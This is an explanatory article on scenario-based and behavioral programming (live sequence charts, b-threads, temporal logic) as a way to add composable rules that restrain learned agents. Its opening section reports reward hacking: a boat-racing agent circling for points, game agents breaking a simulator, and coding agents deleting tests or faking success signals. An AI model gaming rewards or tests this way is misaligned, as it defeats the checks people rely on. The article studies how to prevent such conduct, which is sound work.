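# Writing constraints on learned agents as scenarios that can be composed

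## What is a scenario, and why give scenarios to a learned agent?

Scenario-based programming is a way of building software from many small, separate descriptions of behaviour, called scenarios. Each scenario covers one thing that the system must, may or must not do, and an engine combines the scenarios while the system runs. The method grew out of live sequence charts, a diagram language that Werner Damm and David Harel devised in 1997 and 1998. Since about 2020, researchers have also used scenarios to restrain agents (programs that observe and act) that learned their behaviour rather than having it written by a programmer.

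### Why a reward is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many steps the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so it consists of a mass of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from time t as

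Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A home robot learning to put away a mug might earn positive reward for placing it in the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

That robot comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning systems earned reward without doing what their designers wanted. The best-known case is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 percent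 more than human players on average.

Correcting a reward does not always stop agents from exploiting it. In a set of combat tasks built on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units can regrow their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. Language models that write software can also exploit their reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines training in which the reward comes from running hidden tests on the agent's finished code. Agents can earn this reward by deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or ending the program early with a signal of success.

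When such an agent deletes a test, the person responsible wants it never to do that again and otherwise to behave as before. Retraining is a clumsy way to achieve this. Yerushalmi and colleagues call it infeasible to retrain whenever circumstances or requirements change, because training takes so much time and computing power. A new reward may also change behaviour that nobody had complained about.

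Engineers therefore often leave the network unchanged and add a separate rule alongside it. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) gives the example of DeepRM, a neural-network scheduler that either gives processors and memory to a waiting job or passes and lets running jobs finish. DeepRM did very well against hand-written schedulers, but sometimes the network chose to start a job that did not exist. Its developers added ordinary Python code that detects this case and changes the choice to "pass".

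One such rule does no harm, but problems arise as rules accumulate. DeepRM might well need more of them, since other researchers later found further undesirable behaviours in it. When two rules apply to the same decision, developers need to know which one prevails and whether it matters which the program checks first. In free-form code, the answers depend on details that another developer may overlook. Katz proposed writing these override rules as scenarios instead, so that each is self-contained and a fixed mechanism determines how they interact.

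### Events, and two kinds of requirement

A scheduler, a racing boat and a cash machine are all reactive systems. Manna and Pnueli define a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment, whereas other programs compute a final value and stop. The hard part of building a reactive system is usually managing this interaction rather than the calculation.

Harel and Marelly (2003) noticed that people describe these systems by telling stories about them. A customer explains a cash machine by saying that you insert your card, type your PIN, press this button, and your balance appears. Hardly anyone begins by listing the controller's modes and how it reacts to every possible input in each one. Yet programmers have traditionally had to write that kind of complete account of each component before anything would run.

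A scenario is a precise version of a story of this kind. It is written in terms of events, which are named, observable steps such as "card inserted" and "balance shown" or, for DeepRM, "start the job in slot 3" and "pass". *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) describes a scenario as a partial view of the system, such as a requirement, a use case or a constraint. Partial views are useful because whoever writes the scenario about PINs need not know about the one that counts banknotes, as long as both use the same names for events.

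*Behavioral Programming* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2012) illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. One scenario makes the players take turns. Another forbids marking a square twice, and a third completes a line when the computer already has two marks in it. Suppose the programmer then learns that the computer's defence fails when the opponent takes two opposite corners around its mark in the centre. The programmer can add a scenario that watches for that sequence and replies on an edge square, without changing or even reading the existing scenarios.

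"Never do that" and "always do this" roughly correspond to a distinction Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. A safety property requires that something bad, such as an elevator's door opening between floors, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the elevator opening its door at the floor the passenger chose.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the pair its exact form. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of executions that comply with it. P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

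if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α is ever beyond repair:

for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

Once the door has opened between floors, nothing the elevator does later can undo it. But if a passenger has waited an hour, the doors may still open, so watching for any finite time can't prove that the elevator has failed. Lamport adds in *Liveness* that a deadline changes the classification. A requirement that the doors open within two minutes is a safety property, because any failure is clear once the two minutes are up. By this standard, Harel and Marelly's example of liveness is awkward, because their elevator must open its door within an allotted time.

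Both safety and liveness properties matter for a learned agent. A DeepRM that passed at every step would never start a job that does not exist, but it would be useless. Its owners also want every waiting job to run eventually, which is a liveness property that no single action can violate. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense of the word, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A rule language that handled only prohibitions would therefore leave out the liveness properties people ask for.

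### From sample stories to obligations

Engineers drew scenarios long before anyone ran them as programs. The usual notation was the message sequence chart, which the International Telecommunication Union adopted as a standard. Each object in the system has a vertical line, each message is an arrow from one line to another, and time runs down the page. Harel and Marelly draw one for quick dialling on a mobile phone. The user presses the star key, a digit and Send. The phone's chip then sends the memory a request for the number stored under that digit. The memory returns the number, and the chip places the call.

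Such a chart specifies little besides the order of events. Events higher on a line come before lower ones, and a message is sent before it arrives. The chart doesn't specify whether the memory has to reply or what happens if the line is busy. Under most definitions of its meaning, a system that never does anything satisfies it. Engineers usually assume, often without writing it down, that at least one run of the system should follow the chart from top to bottom. That assumption rules out a phone that does nothing, but not one that dials correctly once and never again.

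Damm and Harel (2001), in *LSCs*, traced the weakness to a change in what designers mean by a chart as a project matures. Early on, a chart shows something that can happen. Later, designers use the same chart to mean that whenever its opening conditions arise, the rest has to follow. The standard notation had no way to mark this difference, and live sequence charts add one.

The marking applies first to whole charts. An existential chart is a sample that at least one run of the system must satisfy, while a universal chart is one that every run must satisfy. Since few duties apply at every moment, a universal chart usually opens with a short scenario called a prechart. Each time the prechart's events occur, the main part of the chart must follow. Every element within a chart also has a temperature, which is hot if the element is mandatory and cold if it is optional. Damm and Harel give these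 temperatures the following meanings.

| Element | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chart | Universal: all runs satisfy it | Existential: at least one run satisfies it |
| Point on an object's line | Hot: the object must move past it | Cold: the object may stop there |
| Message | Hot: once sent, it will arrive | Cold: it may not arrive |
| Condition | Hot: if false, the run aborts as an error | Cold: if false, the chart or subchart simply ends |

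Later work uses the terms a little differently. In *Some Results on the Expressive Power and Complexity of LSCs*, Harel, Maoz and Segall call a message hot if it must eventually be sent and cold if it may or may not be sent.

Their survey includes a small universal chart from the specification of a mobile phone. Its trigger is the user closing the cover, after which four messages must follow. The chip sends the speaker StartRing(Silent), then the speaker sends itself Sound(Silent) and goes quiet. The display sets its state to Time, then turns its background green. Each pair must occur in that order, but the two pairs can interleave in any way. The display may finish before the speaker has started, for example, or the two may alternate, so six sequences are legal in total.

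A phone can break this rule in two ways. If the background turns green before the display has switched to the time, an observer can detect the violation immediately, at least under the strict reading, which allows the chart's messages only at their proper places. (A tolerant reading ignores extra messages as long as each required one also occurs where it should.) If the cover closes and the speaker never goes quiet, the phone has failed to meet an obligation, but an observer can never prove it because the chart sets no deadline. The chart therefore contains both a safety property and a liveness property. If nobody ever closes the cover, the chart imposes no requirements, which is close to the old problem of the idle system. Damm and Harel recommended that tools check whether at least one run reaches the trigger.

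To forbid a sequence of events, the designer puts the whole sequence into the prechart and makes the main chart a single hot condition that is always false. Any run that completes the sequence violates this condition and counts as an error. Harel and Marelly call this an anti-scenario, and suggest it for cases such as a missile that fires when the radar has no lock on the target. This is enough for judging a finished design, but it catches the error too late to control a running system, because the missile has already fired by the time the sequence is complete. An engine that executes such charts has to avoid the last step, which is harder than recognising it.

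### From diagrams to learned agents

Damm and Harel's language first appeared as a technical report in April 1998, then in a shorter conference version in 1999 and in full in 2001. It was then a language for requirements. Engineers would write the charts, build the system by other means, and compare the two. In 2003, Harel and Marelly presented the Play-Engine, a tool that runs a set of charts without first building another program from them. They called this play-out. Its companion, play-in, lets a user create charts by clicking through a mock-up of the system, so that people who cannot read the notation can contribute. Harel and Marelly claimed that the requirements could themselves be the finished program, but they said it was still an open question which kinds of system this would suit and how to build large ones.

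Between 2010 and 2012, Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss extended the idea from diagrams to ordinary programming languages, starting with Java, and called the approach behavioral programming. In this approach, a scenario is a b-thread, a sequential thread of code that requests, waits for or blocks events. A b-thread can express a prohibition directly by blocking the forbidden event before it can happen.

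That suits a neural network well, because nobody needs to understand the network to block one of its outputs. In 2020, Katz treated the trained network as one more scenario in the program and let other scenarios forbid the actions it proposed. In 2022, Yerushalmi and colleagues used scenarios during training to lower the agent's reward whenever it took a forbidden action. The newest work uses language models to write scenarios. *From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (2026) studies development with their help. One of its examples is the card game Taki, where b-threads for strategy extend the game without changing the b-threads for its rules.

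How far scenarios can go with a learned agent depends on whether a rule can be expressed as events, whether the rules are compatible, and whether people can keep the rules correct. "Never start a job in an empty slot" translates into events almost word for word, but "fix the fault, don't just satisfy the tests" requires someone to work out which observable step counts as cheating. People write the rules separately, and two sensible prohibitions may together leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to do. Katz expects override rules to need additions and repairs for as long as the system is in use, and the person who knows what a rule should be may be a dispatcher or a nurse who has never written code.

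## How do independent scenarios combine into one behaviour?

Even when several people write scenarios separately, the program must still choose a single next action. Behavioral programming combines the scenarios into one sequence of events using a protocol that is the same for every program. No b-thread calls another directly.

### One cycle of the protocol

A b-thread runs like ordinary code until it reaches a synchronisation point, where it pauses and declares which events it requests, waits for and blocks. Requesting an event proposes it for selection, waiting for an event means the b-thread will resume if it occurs, and blocking an event forbids it for now. Once every b-thread has paused, the arbiter picks one event that at least one b-thread requests and none blocks. The b-threads that requested or waited for this event then run to their next synchronisation point. The rest stay paused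 and their declarations carry over to the next round, so a request for a blocked event remains in force and may succeed later.

In *Programming Coordinated Behavior in Java* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2010), a b-thread must list the events it requests one by one, because the arbiter selects from that list. For the events it waits for or blocks, a b-thread can use a test instead of a list, such as "any event that starts a job", so a prohibition can cover events that another programmer adds later.

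The usual teaching example is a controller that fills a bath with three measures of hot water and three of cold. The version below uses BPpy, a Python library, and adapts a program from *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Formal Methods* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025). Each `yield sync` is a synchronisation point.

```python
HOT, COLD = BEvent("HOT"), BEvent("COLD")

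@thread
def hot_tap():
    for _ in range(3):
        yield sync(request=HOT)

@thread
def cold_tap():
    for _ in range(3):
        yield sync(request=COLD)

@thread
def alternate():
    while True:
        yield sync(waitFor=HOT, block=COLD)
        yield sync(waitFor=COLD, block=HOT)
```

Suppose first that the program contains only the two taps. Until one tap has finished, the arbiter can choose either HOT or COLD in each round. A complete run can be any of the 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 arrangements of three HOTs and three COLDs. In one of them, all the hot water comes first. To keep the temperature steady, the programmer adds `alternate`, which requests nothing and blocks each event in turn.

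| Round | Requested | Blocked | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HOT, COLD | COLD | HOT |
| 2 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD |
| 3 | HOT, COLD | COLD | HOT |
| 4 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD |
| 5 | HOT, COLD | COLD | HOT |
| 6 | COLD | HOT | COLD |

After round 6, no requests remain and the program stops. Only one of the 20 orders is left, and the programmer has not changed the code for either tap.

The exact wording of the third b-thread affects which runs are possible. Yaacov and colleagues use a looser version that only forbids two HOTs in a row. This leaves four complete orders, but it also allows runs that get stuck before finishing. If all three COLDs come first, one HOT can follow, but the second HOT then has to wait for some other event, and no b-thread requests one. Every requested event is blocked, with two measures of hot water still to pour.

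*From Stories to Bugs* (Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2026) uses the same protocol to generate tests for online shops and other web services. In its introductory example, one b-thread presses a green button three times and another presses a red button ten times. The presses can interleave in 286 ways. Adding a third b-thread that forbids two green presses in a row cuts the number of complete runs to 165, again without any change to the first two.

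### The formal definition

Harel, Marron and Weiss define a b-thread as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states joined by arrows that carry the names of events, together with two functions that give its requests and blocks. Formally, it is a tuple

⟨S, E, →, init, R, B⟩

where S is the set of states, E the set of events the b-thread knows about, → the arrows, and init the starting state. R(s) is the set of events that the b-thread requests in state s, and B(s) is the set that it blocks there. A state corresponds to a pause in the code, including the values of the b-thread's variables at that moment. The tuple needs no separate entry for awaited events, because a b-thread awaits an event in a state if that event would move it to another state.

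A program of n b-threads is the product of their transition systems. Its state is a list ⟨s₁, …, sₙ⟩ with one entry for each b-thread. Event e can take the program from this state to ⟨s′₁, …, s′ₙ⟩ exactly when

e ∈ R₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(sₙ)  and  e ∉ B₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(sₙ)

and, for every b-thread i,

if e ∈ Eᵢ, then sᵢ moves to s′ᵢ along an arrow labelled e; if e ∉ Eᵢ, then s′ᵢ = sᵢ.

The first line is the arbiter's condition, and the second moves every b-thread that the event affects and leaves the others in place. In the bath program, each tap has four states, for zero to three measures poured so far. The two taps together have 16 states, which form a four-by-four grid, and the 20 orders are the paths from one corner to the opposite corner. `alternate` has two states, so adding it gives 32 possible combinations, but the program can reach only seven of them.

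The 2010 definition gives each b-thread its own event set, Eᵢ, so an existing b-thread automatically ignores a new kind of event that lies outside its set. *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* (2020) instead uses one event set for the whole program.

### One request proposes, one block vetoes

Harel, Kantor and Katz (2013), in *Relaxing Synchronization Constraints in Behavioral Programs*, write the arbiter's options in program state q as a set of enabled events:

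E(q) = (R₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(sₙ)) \ (B₁(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(sₙ))

In this formula, an event needs only one request to be proposed, but any b-thread can veto it by blocking it, no matter how many others request it.

Adding a b-thread that only blocks events can remove sequences of events from a program's behaviour but never add any. At the start, the old b-threads are in the same states as before and make the same requests. The new b-thread requests nothing, so any event the arbiter picks is one that an old b-thread requested and no old b-thread blocked. The old program could have picked the same event, and its b-threads would then have moved to the same states. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so every finite run of the new program is also a possible beginning of a run of the old one. This argument assumes that b-threads influence each other only through events. If the new b-thread also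 changes a variable that an old one reads, the guarantee no longer holds.

A b-thread that only blocks events cannot break a safety property that the program already had, because a violation of a safety property always shows in a finite run. It can, however, break a liveness property. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) gives the example of a railway crossing where one b-thread requests three freight trains, another requests three maintenance trains, and a third keeps requesting passenger trains. An added b-thread then blocks each further freight train until a maintenance train has passed. If all the maintenance trains come first, one freight train can follow, but the other two never arrive. The program still doesn't halt, because passenger trains keep running.

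Blocking also makes it possible to correct a program without changing its existing code. In *Non-intrusive repair of reactive programs*, Harel, Katz and colleagues (2012) take a recorded run that ends badly and automatically generate a small b-thread that prevents that run.

Adding a b-thread that requests events without blocking any has the opposite effect. All the old sequences remain possible, and new ones may appear. But requests do not always add up, because one occurrence of an event satisfies every b-thread that is requesting it. Someone who wants a fourth measure of hot water might add a b-thread that requests HOT once, but the bath would still get three, because the first HOT would satisfy both the new b-thread and `hot_tap`. To get a fourth, the new b-thread has to wait for three HOTs before requesting another.

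Merging requests is often convenient, since several tactics in a game can recommend the same move without the program making it twice. It can also make one b-thread depend on another in ways that the code does not show. *Programming Coordinated Behavior in Java* includes a maze robot that can only move forward or turn a quarter circle clockwise. One b-thread requests three turns after every forward move, which leaves the robot facing left. The example then adds uneven wheels, which sometimes swing the robot an extra quarter circle clockwise. The patch is a b-thread that waits for a signal of this drift and requests six turns. Three of these merge with the turns already requested, and the other three undo the drift. The patch changes no existing code, but the programmer who wrote it had to know that another b-thread requests three turns, because otherwise six would be the wrong number.

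An override rule for a learned agent may need both a block and a request. In DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, a block can stop the network from starting a job that does not exist. But if the network has proposed nothing else, a b-thread must also request "pass", or the scheduler has no permitted action.

### Play-out and super-steps

The b-thread protocol grew out of play-out, an older method of running live sequence charts directly. *Specifying and executing behavioral requirements* (Harel and Marelly, 2003) explains play-out using the universal charts of a mobile phone. In the quick-dialling chart, the user's three key presses (star, a digit and Send) form the prechart, and the main chart has the phone try the call up to three times if the line is busy.

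When the user presses star, the engine creates a live copy of the chart. The copy includes a cut, which records how far each object has moved down its line. The digit and Send each advance the cut. If the user presses star again instead of a digit, the engine discards the copy because that event is in the chart but not due yet. It then starts a new copy. This isn't an error, because a prechart only describes when the main chart applies. Once Send completes the prechart, the copy becomes active and the engine must carry out the main chart. Several copies of one chart can be live at once, each with its own cut.

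The engine now looks for an event that is due in an active chart and would not violate any other chart. It performs the event and advances every chart in which that event is due. It repeats this until it has no more events to perform and the system is stable. This whole reaction to one user action is called a super-step. Harel and colleagues later restated the method in terms of b-threads. An event that is due in a chart is awaited, and it is also requested if the engine should perform it. An event that the charts currently forbid is blocked.

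Neither a chart nor a b-thread can block events from the outside world. If the user does something that violates an active chart, the engine treats the run as illegal if any object in the chart is at a hot point, where that object must move on. Otherwise the engine just closes the chart. Scenarios can therefore stop a learned agent from choosing an action, but not an obstacle from appearing in front of it.

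B-threads can work the same way if outside events enter the program only when no internal event can be selected. In the Java library, a programmer arranges this by giving the lowest priority to the b-thread that reports outside events. The other b-threads must then reach a point where none of the events they request can be selected. In the tic-tac-toe program, one b-thread endlessly requests default moves for the computer. The program waits for the human player only because the turn-taking b-thread blocks the computer's moves after each one. Without that block, the computer would fill the board before accepting any input.

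### Choosing among permitted events

After the protocol rules out events, more than one often remains. The basic form of play-out, which its developers call naive, takes any event that is currently allowed. *BPjs* (Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel, 2018), a JavaScript framework for behavioral programs, makes the arbiter's policy replaceable. Its simplest policy chooses at random among the permitted events. Others rank whole b-threads or individual requests, or follow the order in which a b-thread lists its requests.

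The Java library ranks b-threads and then the events within each one, so a program given the same inputs always produces the same run. If `hot_tap` ranks first, the two taps alone always pour three measures of hot water and then three of cold. Adding `alternate` changes this to HOT, COLD, HOT, COLD, HOT, COLD. That order was among the original 20, so it is still true that blocking never adds a sequence. But a new prohibition can make the program follow a permitted sequence that no test under the old ranking would have shown.

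Bar-Sinai and colleagues recommend starting with the random policy. It can produce every sequence that the protocol permits, so a program that passes a check under it should also pass under any narrower policy. Programmers can then refine the policy without repeating the check. This works for requirements on all runs, but not for existential charts. An existential chart requires only that at least one run follow it, and a narrower policy may exclude every such run.

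Priorities make b-threads less independent. In the tic-tac-toe program, the b-thread that completes the computer's own line must outrank the one that blocks the opponent's, or the computer will pass up a win to defend. Both must outrank the default moves. The b-thread that declares a draw after nine moves must rank below those that detect a win, since the ninth move may be the winning one. Harel, Marron and Weiss argue that it helps to keep these rankings outside the b-threads, where a programmer can see and change them. It does help, but someone who adds a tactic still has to work out where it ranks among the existing ones, and separate scenarios were supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. In *Towards behavioral programming in distributed architectures*, Harel, Kantor and colleagues (2015) warn that with priorities and blocking available, even small additions can have vast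 effects. They suggest that developers may want to restrict what new b-threads can do.

To choose well, the engine sometimes has to look further than the next event. *Smart Play-Out of Behavioral Requirements* (Harel, Kugler and colleagues, 2002) gives an example with two charts for a phone. In the first chart, when the user presses the power button, the display turns green and later red, and the antenna also opens. The second chart requires the display to be green when the antenna opens. Naive play-out may choose the order green, red, open, which violates the second chart even though each step is permitted when the engine takes it. The order green, open, red satisfies both charts. Smart play-out searches for such an order one super-step ahead, and other arbiters learn from experience which choices turn out well. Searching takes time, so Bar-Sinai and colleagues suggest that a drone could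 look ahead when no obstacle is near and switch to a faster policy when one is.

### The cost of waiting for every b-thread

The arbiter waits until every b-thread has paused, so a b-thread that does something slow between two synchronisation points delays the whole program, and one that never reaches its next point stops it altogether. The coordination itself takes little time. Harel, Marron and Weiss reported in 2010 that their first Java version handled thousands of events per second with thousands of b-threads.

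*Relaxing Synchronization Constraints in Behavioral Programs* illustrates this with a vending machine. A maintenance b-thread sleeps for a fixed time and then requests a check of temperature and humidity. Under the ordinary protocol, the machine accepts no coins while this b-thread sleeps. Harel, Kantor and Katz therefore propose eager execution, in which the arbiter may choose an event before every b-thread has arrived, if the missing b-threads could not affect whether the event is permitted. In the simpler version, the engine keeps a list of the events each b-thread might ever block. The arbiter can select an event at once if a paused b-thread requests it, no paused b-thread blocks it, and it appears on none of the missing b-threads' lists. The engine then queues the event for the missing b-threads. The maintenance b-thread never blocks anything, so the machine can keep selling while that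 b-thread sleeps.

A more precise version calculates each b-thread's states in advance and uses them to predict its next declarations. Both versions produce only sequences of events that the ordinary protocol could have produced, provided the lists are complete. The programmer can write the lists by hand, and if a list omits an event that the b-thread blocks, the arbiter may select that event before the veto arrives.

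Harel, Kantor and colleagues also describe how to avoid some of the waiting by dividing the b-threads into groups. Each group synchronises internally and exchanges messages with the others without waiting for them. A drone could have one group that adjusts its balance many times a second and another that plans its route at a slower pace. Unlike eager execution, this changes what a block can do, because each arbiter uses only the declarations from its own group. A rule in the route-planning group against flying over a school could not block a motor command in the balancing group. A prohibition is only certain to stop an action if it is in the same group as the b-thread that requests the action.

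## What can scenarios express, and what can they not?

People cannot write every requirement as a scenario, although the protocol can combine any scenarios they do write. Researchers have translated live sequence charts into temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events, and so determined much of what the charts can and cannot express.

### A chart as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four main operators to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Each operator describes a single run of a system from some step onward.

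| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds at this step and at every later one |
| F p | p holds at this step or at some later one |
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | q holds at this step or at some later one, and p holds at every step before that |

A system usually has many possible runs, and it satisfies an LTL formula if all of them do. The richer logic CTL* adds A, which means "on every run that continues from here", and E, which means "on at least one run that continues from here". Both can appear anywhere in a formula. For instance, AG EF p means that whatever has happened so far, the system can still reach a state where p holds. CTL is the part of CTL* in which every G, F, X or U comes directly after an A or an E.

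Kugler, Harel and colleagues (2005), in *Temporal Logic for Scenario-Based Specifications*, show how to turn charts into formulas. Their simplest example is a universal chart for a mobile phone: whenever the user opens the cover, the speaker must go silent. With *open* and *silent* as names for the two events, the basic translation is

AG(open → X((¬open ∧ ¬silent) U silent))

In words, on every run and at every step, if the cover opens, then from the next step on neither event occurs until the speaker goes silent. The U also requires the speaker to go silent eventually. A run therefore violates the formula if the user opens the cover twice before the speaker has reacted, a restriction that is easy to miss in the diagram. Under the tolerant reading of the chart, the formula is just G(open → F silent), which allows a second opening.

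An existential chart becomes a formula that begins with EF, because at least one run must follow the chart at some point. Whether a chart is existential or universal, its formula needs only one quantifier over runs, at the front. Kugler and colleagues translated a core version of the language, without variables, into CTL* in this way. They also showed that universal charts can be expressed in both LTL and CTL, and existential charts in CTL.

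### Requirements that no core chart captures

The translation does not work in reverse, so the core language is strictly weaker than CTL*. For example, it cannot express that stopping the agent must remain possible at every point, a requirement that matters for any agent people may need to interrupt. In CTL*, this is AG EF stop, with an E nested inside an A.

Two agents show why charts cannot require that *stop* always remain possible. The first can produce any sequence of events, and *stop* can always occur. The second can do the same if its first event is *a*, but if its first event is *b*, *stop* can never occur. Every run of the second agent is also a run of the first, so the second satisfies every universal chart that the first satisfies. An existential chart needs only one run that follows it at some point, and the second agent has such a run among those that start with *a*. The second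 agent therefore satisfies any set of charts that the first satisfies, even though it can make *stop* impossible.

Damm and Harel noted that an extended language could allow some nesting. They left it out because they considered it too complex, and unnecessary for how people use sequence charts. The second reason is less convincing for learned agents.

Besides the gap in nesting, some plain LTL formulas have no equivalent chart, as Harel and colleagues report in their survey of the charts' expressive power. One is F(a ∧ X a), which requires *a* to occur twice in a row at some point. In *Relating Inter-Agent and Intra-Agent Specifications*, Bontemps (2005) proved the same for F(a ∧ F b), which requires *a* at some point and *b* at some point after it.

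The proof relies on the fact that a core universal chart applies wherever its trigger occurs in a run. If a run γ violates the chart, so does any longer run that ends in γ, including the run that consists of *a*, then *b*, then γ. That run satisfies F(a ∧ F b), so any chart that rules out at least one run also rules out a run that the requirement allows. Only charts that forbid nothing avoid this. The same argument applies to F a, the requirement that *a* happen at least once.

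Core charts can therefore impose only recurring duties, such as "after every task, save a backup." They cannot express a one-off duty such as "save a backup at some point." Kugler and colleagues add a label, Initial, that makes a chart apply only once, at the start of the run. With this label and a trigger that is always true, a chart can express F p. Another addition, a loop that may repeat any number of times, lets a chart require a message to occur in complete groups of n, which LTL cannot express.

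### Short charts, long formulas

The basic translation must list every order in which the chart's messages may occur. The chart in which closing the phone's cover triggers four messages allows six orders, but ten messages in no fixed order allow 10! = 3,628,800. Kugler and colleagues found a shorter translation that treats the messages in pairs. If message x must come before message y, the formula requires that y does not occur until x has. The formula's length is polynomial in the number of messages, provided no message appears twice in the chart.

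Bontemps removed that condition for charts without alternative branches. For a chart of size n, the size of the resulting formula is at most on the order of n⁶, counting repeated parts once. This bound is still large, since n⁶ is 64 million when n is 20. Klose, Toben and colleagues, who work on verifying systems against charts, report that the LTL formulas become prohibitively large even for moderately sized charts.

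Automata, which are sets of states joined by arrows for events, can be much larger than charts that express the same constraint. Bontemps gives an example in which n trigger events occur in any order, followed by a marker, and the system must then produce n responses in the same order. For ten triggers, the charts need 521 points in total because they only compare events two at a time. An automaton needs at least 3.6 million states, one for each order in which the triggers could have occurred before the marker. Bontemps calls the charts "highly succinct, but inexpressive" and considers this a good trade-off, arguing that general-purpose logics are probably too expressive for everyday use. A case study in the same work supports this view, but it covers only one system.

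### Requesting an event does not guarantee it

Behavioral programming's original protocol can enforce only safety properties. Its arbiter checks each event only against the current declarations, so an infinite run is legal if every finite beginning of it passes these checks. An illegal run must therefore fail a check at some step, as Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property requires.

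A b-thread that requests an event three times has therefore only proposed it three times. No rule requires the arbiter ever to grant a request, so the program for the railway crossing could run passenger trains forever while two freight trains waited.

In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, Yaacov and colleagues add a mark called must-finish, which a b-thread can attach to any synchronisation point. It means that the b-thread must not stay at such points for ever. Formally, each b-thread i gets a function Lᵢ that assigns 1 to its marked states and 0 to the others. A run is live if

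for every b-thread i and every time t, there is a later time t′ > t at which Lᵢ = 0.

A b-thread may enter marked states as often as it likes, as long as it always gets out of them again. For DeepRM, the neural-network scheduler, the owners' wish that a waiting job should eventually run could look like this, with a single place in the queue:

```python
@thread
def no_job_waits_forever():
    while True:
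        yield sync(waitFor=JOB_ARRIVES)
        yield sync(waitFor=JOB_STARTS, mustFinish=True)
```

If the scheduler passes at every step after a job arrives, this b-thread stays at the marked point and the run is not live. The b-thread requests nothing, so the scheduler still chooses when to start the job. But the mark sets no deadline, so a scheduler that passes a million times before starting each job also produces live runs. An owner who cares about the delay would do better with another safety property, written as a b-thread that counts the steps and blocks "pass" after the hundredth.

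With the mark, the arbiter can no longer judge each event separately, because a permitted event may lead to a state from which a marked b-thread can never proceed. The engine therefore has to look ahead, and for some requirements no engine can look far enough. Yaacov and colleagues mention "win the game" as an appealing line to write in a chess program. Checkmate is a definite event, but no mechanism carries out such an instruction directly. The programmer would instead have to write a reply to every move the opponent might make, which is far more than they meant to specify.

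### A test on 55 common requirements

Yaacov and colleagues tested how well b-threads cover the requirements that engineers usually write, using a published collection of 55 patterns from industrial specifications. Each pattern combines a kind of requirement, such as the absence or existence of something, with a scope, such as "always" or "after q". The original declarations were enough for the 37 patterns without a liveness property, and with the mark Yaacov and colleagues could write the other 18 as short b-threads too.

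The pattern "p occurs after q" takes two lines. The b-thread waits for a step at which q holds and p does not, then waits for p at a marked point. The pattern "s responds to p, after q until r" is harder. It means that once q has occurred, an s must follow every p before r. While a p remains unanswered, the b-thread both blocks r and waits for s at a marked point.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the b-threads with a model checker, a program that explores every state another program can reach. They ran each b-thread beside one that always requests every event, and checked that every live run satisfied the pattern. This detects a b-thread that allows a bad run, but not one that forbids good runs as well as bad ones. The patterns also require p, q, r and s to be defined already, and in a real project, deciding what counts as p may take most of the effort.

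The mark alone cannot express "eventually always p", which means that from some step on, p holds for ever, as when a robot finally settles in its dock. An ordinary b-thread is deterministic, so the events so far determine its state. Suppose such a b-thread accepted exactly the right runs. It could never block anything, because any finite beginning can still turn into a good run. If p kept holding, the b-thread would eventually have to reach an unmarked state, since p might hold for ever. Now let p fail once and then hold until the b-thread reaches an unmarked state again, as it must for the same reason. Repeating this produces a run that counts as live because the b-thread always leaves its marked states, even though p fails infinitely often.

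The b-thread's behavior must depend on when p has failed for the last time, which past events cannot reveal, so Yaacov and colleagues let it guess. They give each event an extra property that no b-thread constrains, so a b-thread can treat the property's value as a free choice. The b-thread stays in a marked loop until the choice is "leave", and from then on it blocks every event in which p fails. The mark requires it to leave the loop eventually, and every good run is possible under some series of choices.

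Core universal charts have the same limit. Bontemps proved that deterministic Büchi automata can recognise everything these charts express. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite run if the run keeps returning to certain states. With the mark and a free choice, b-threads can also imitate nondeterministic Büchi automata, which can express strictly more than LTL. B-threads can therefore express all but a few practical requirements on a single run.

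### What each declaration saves

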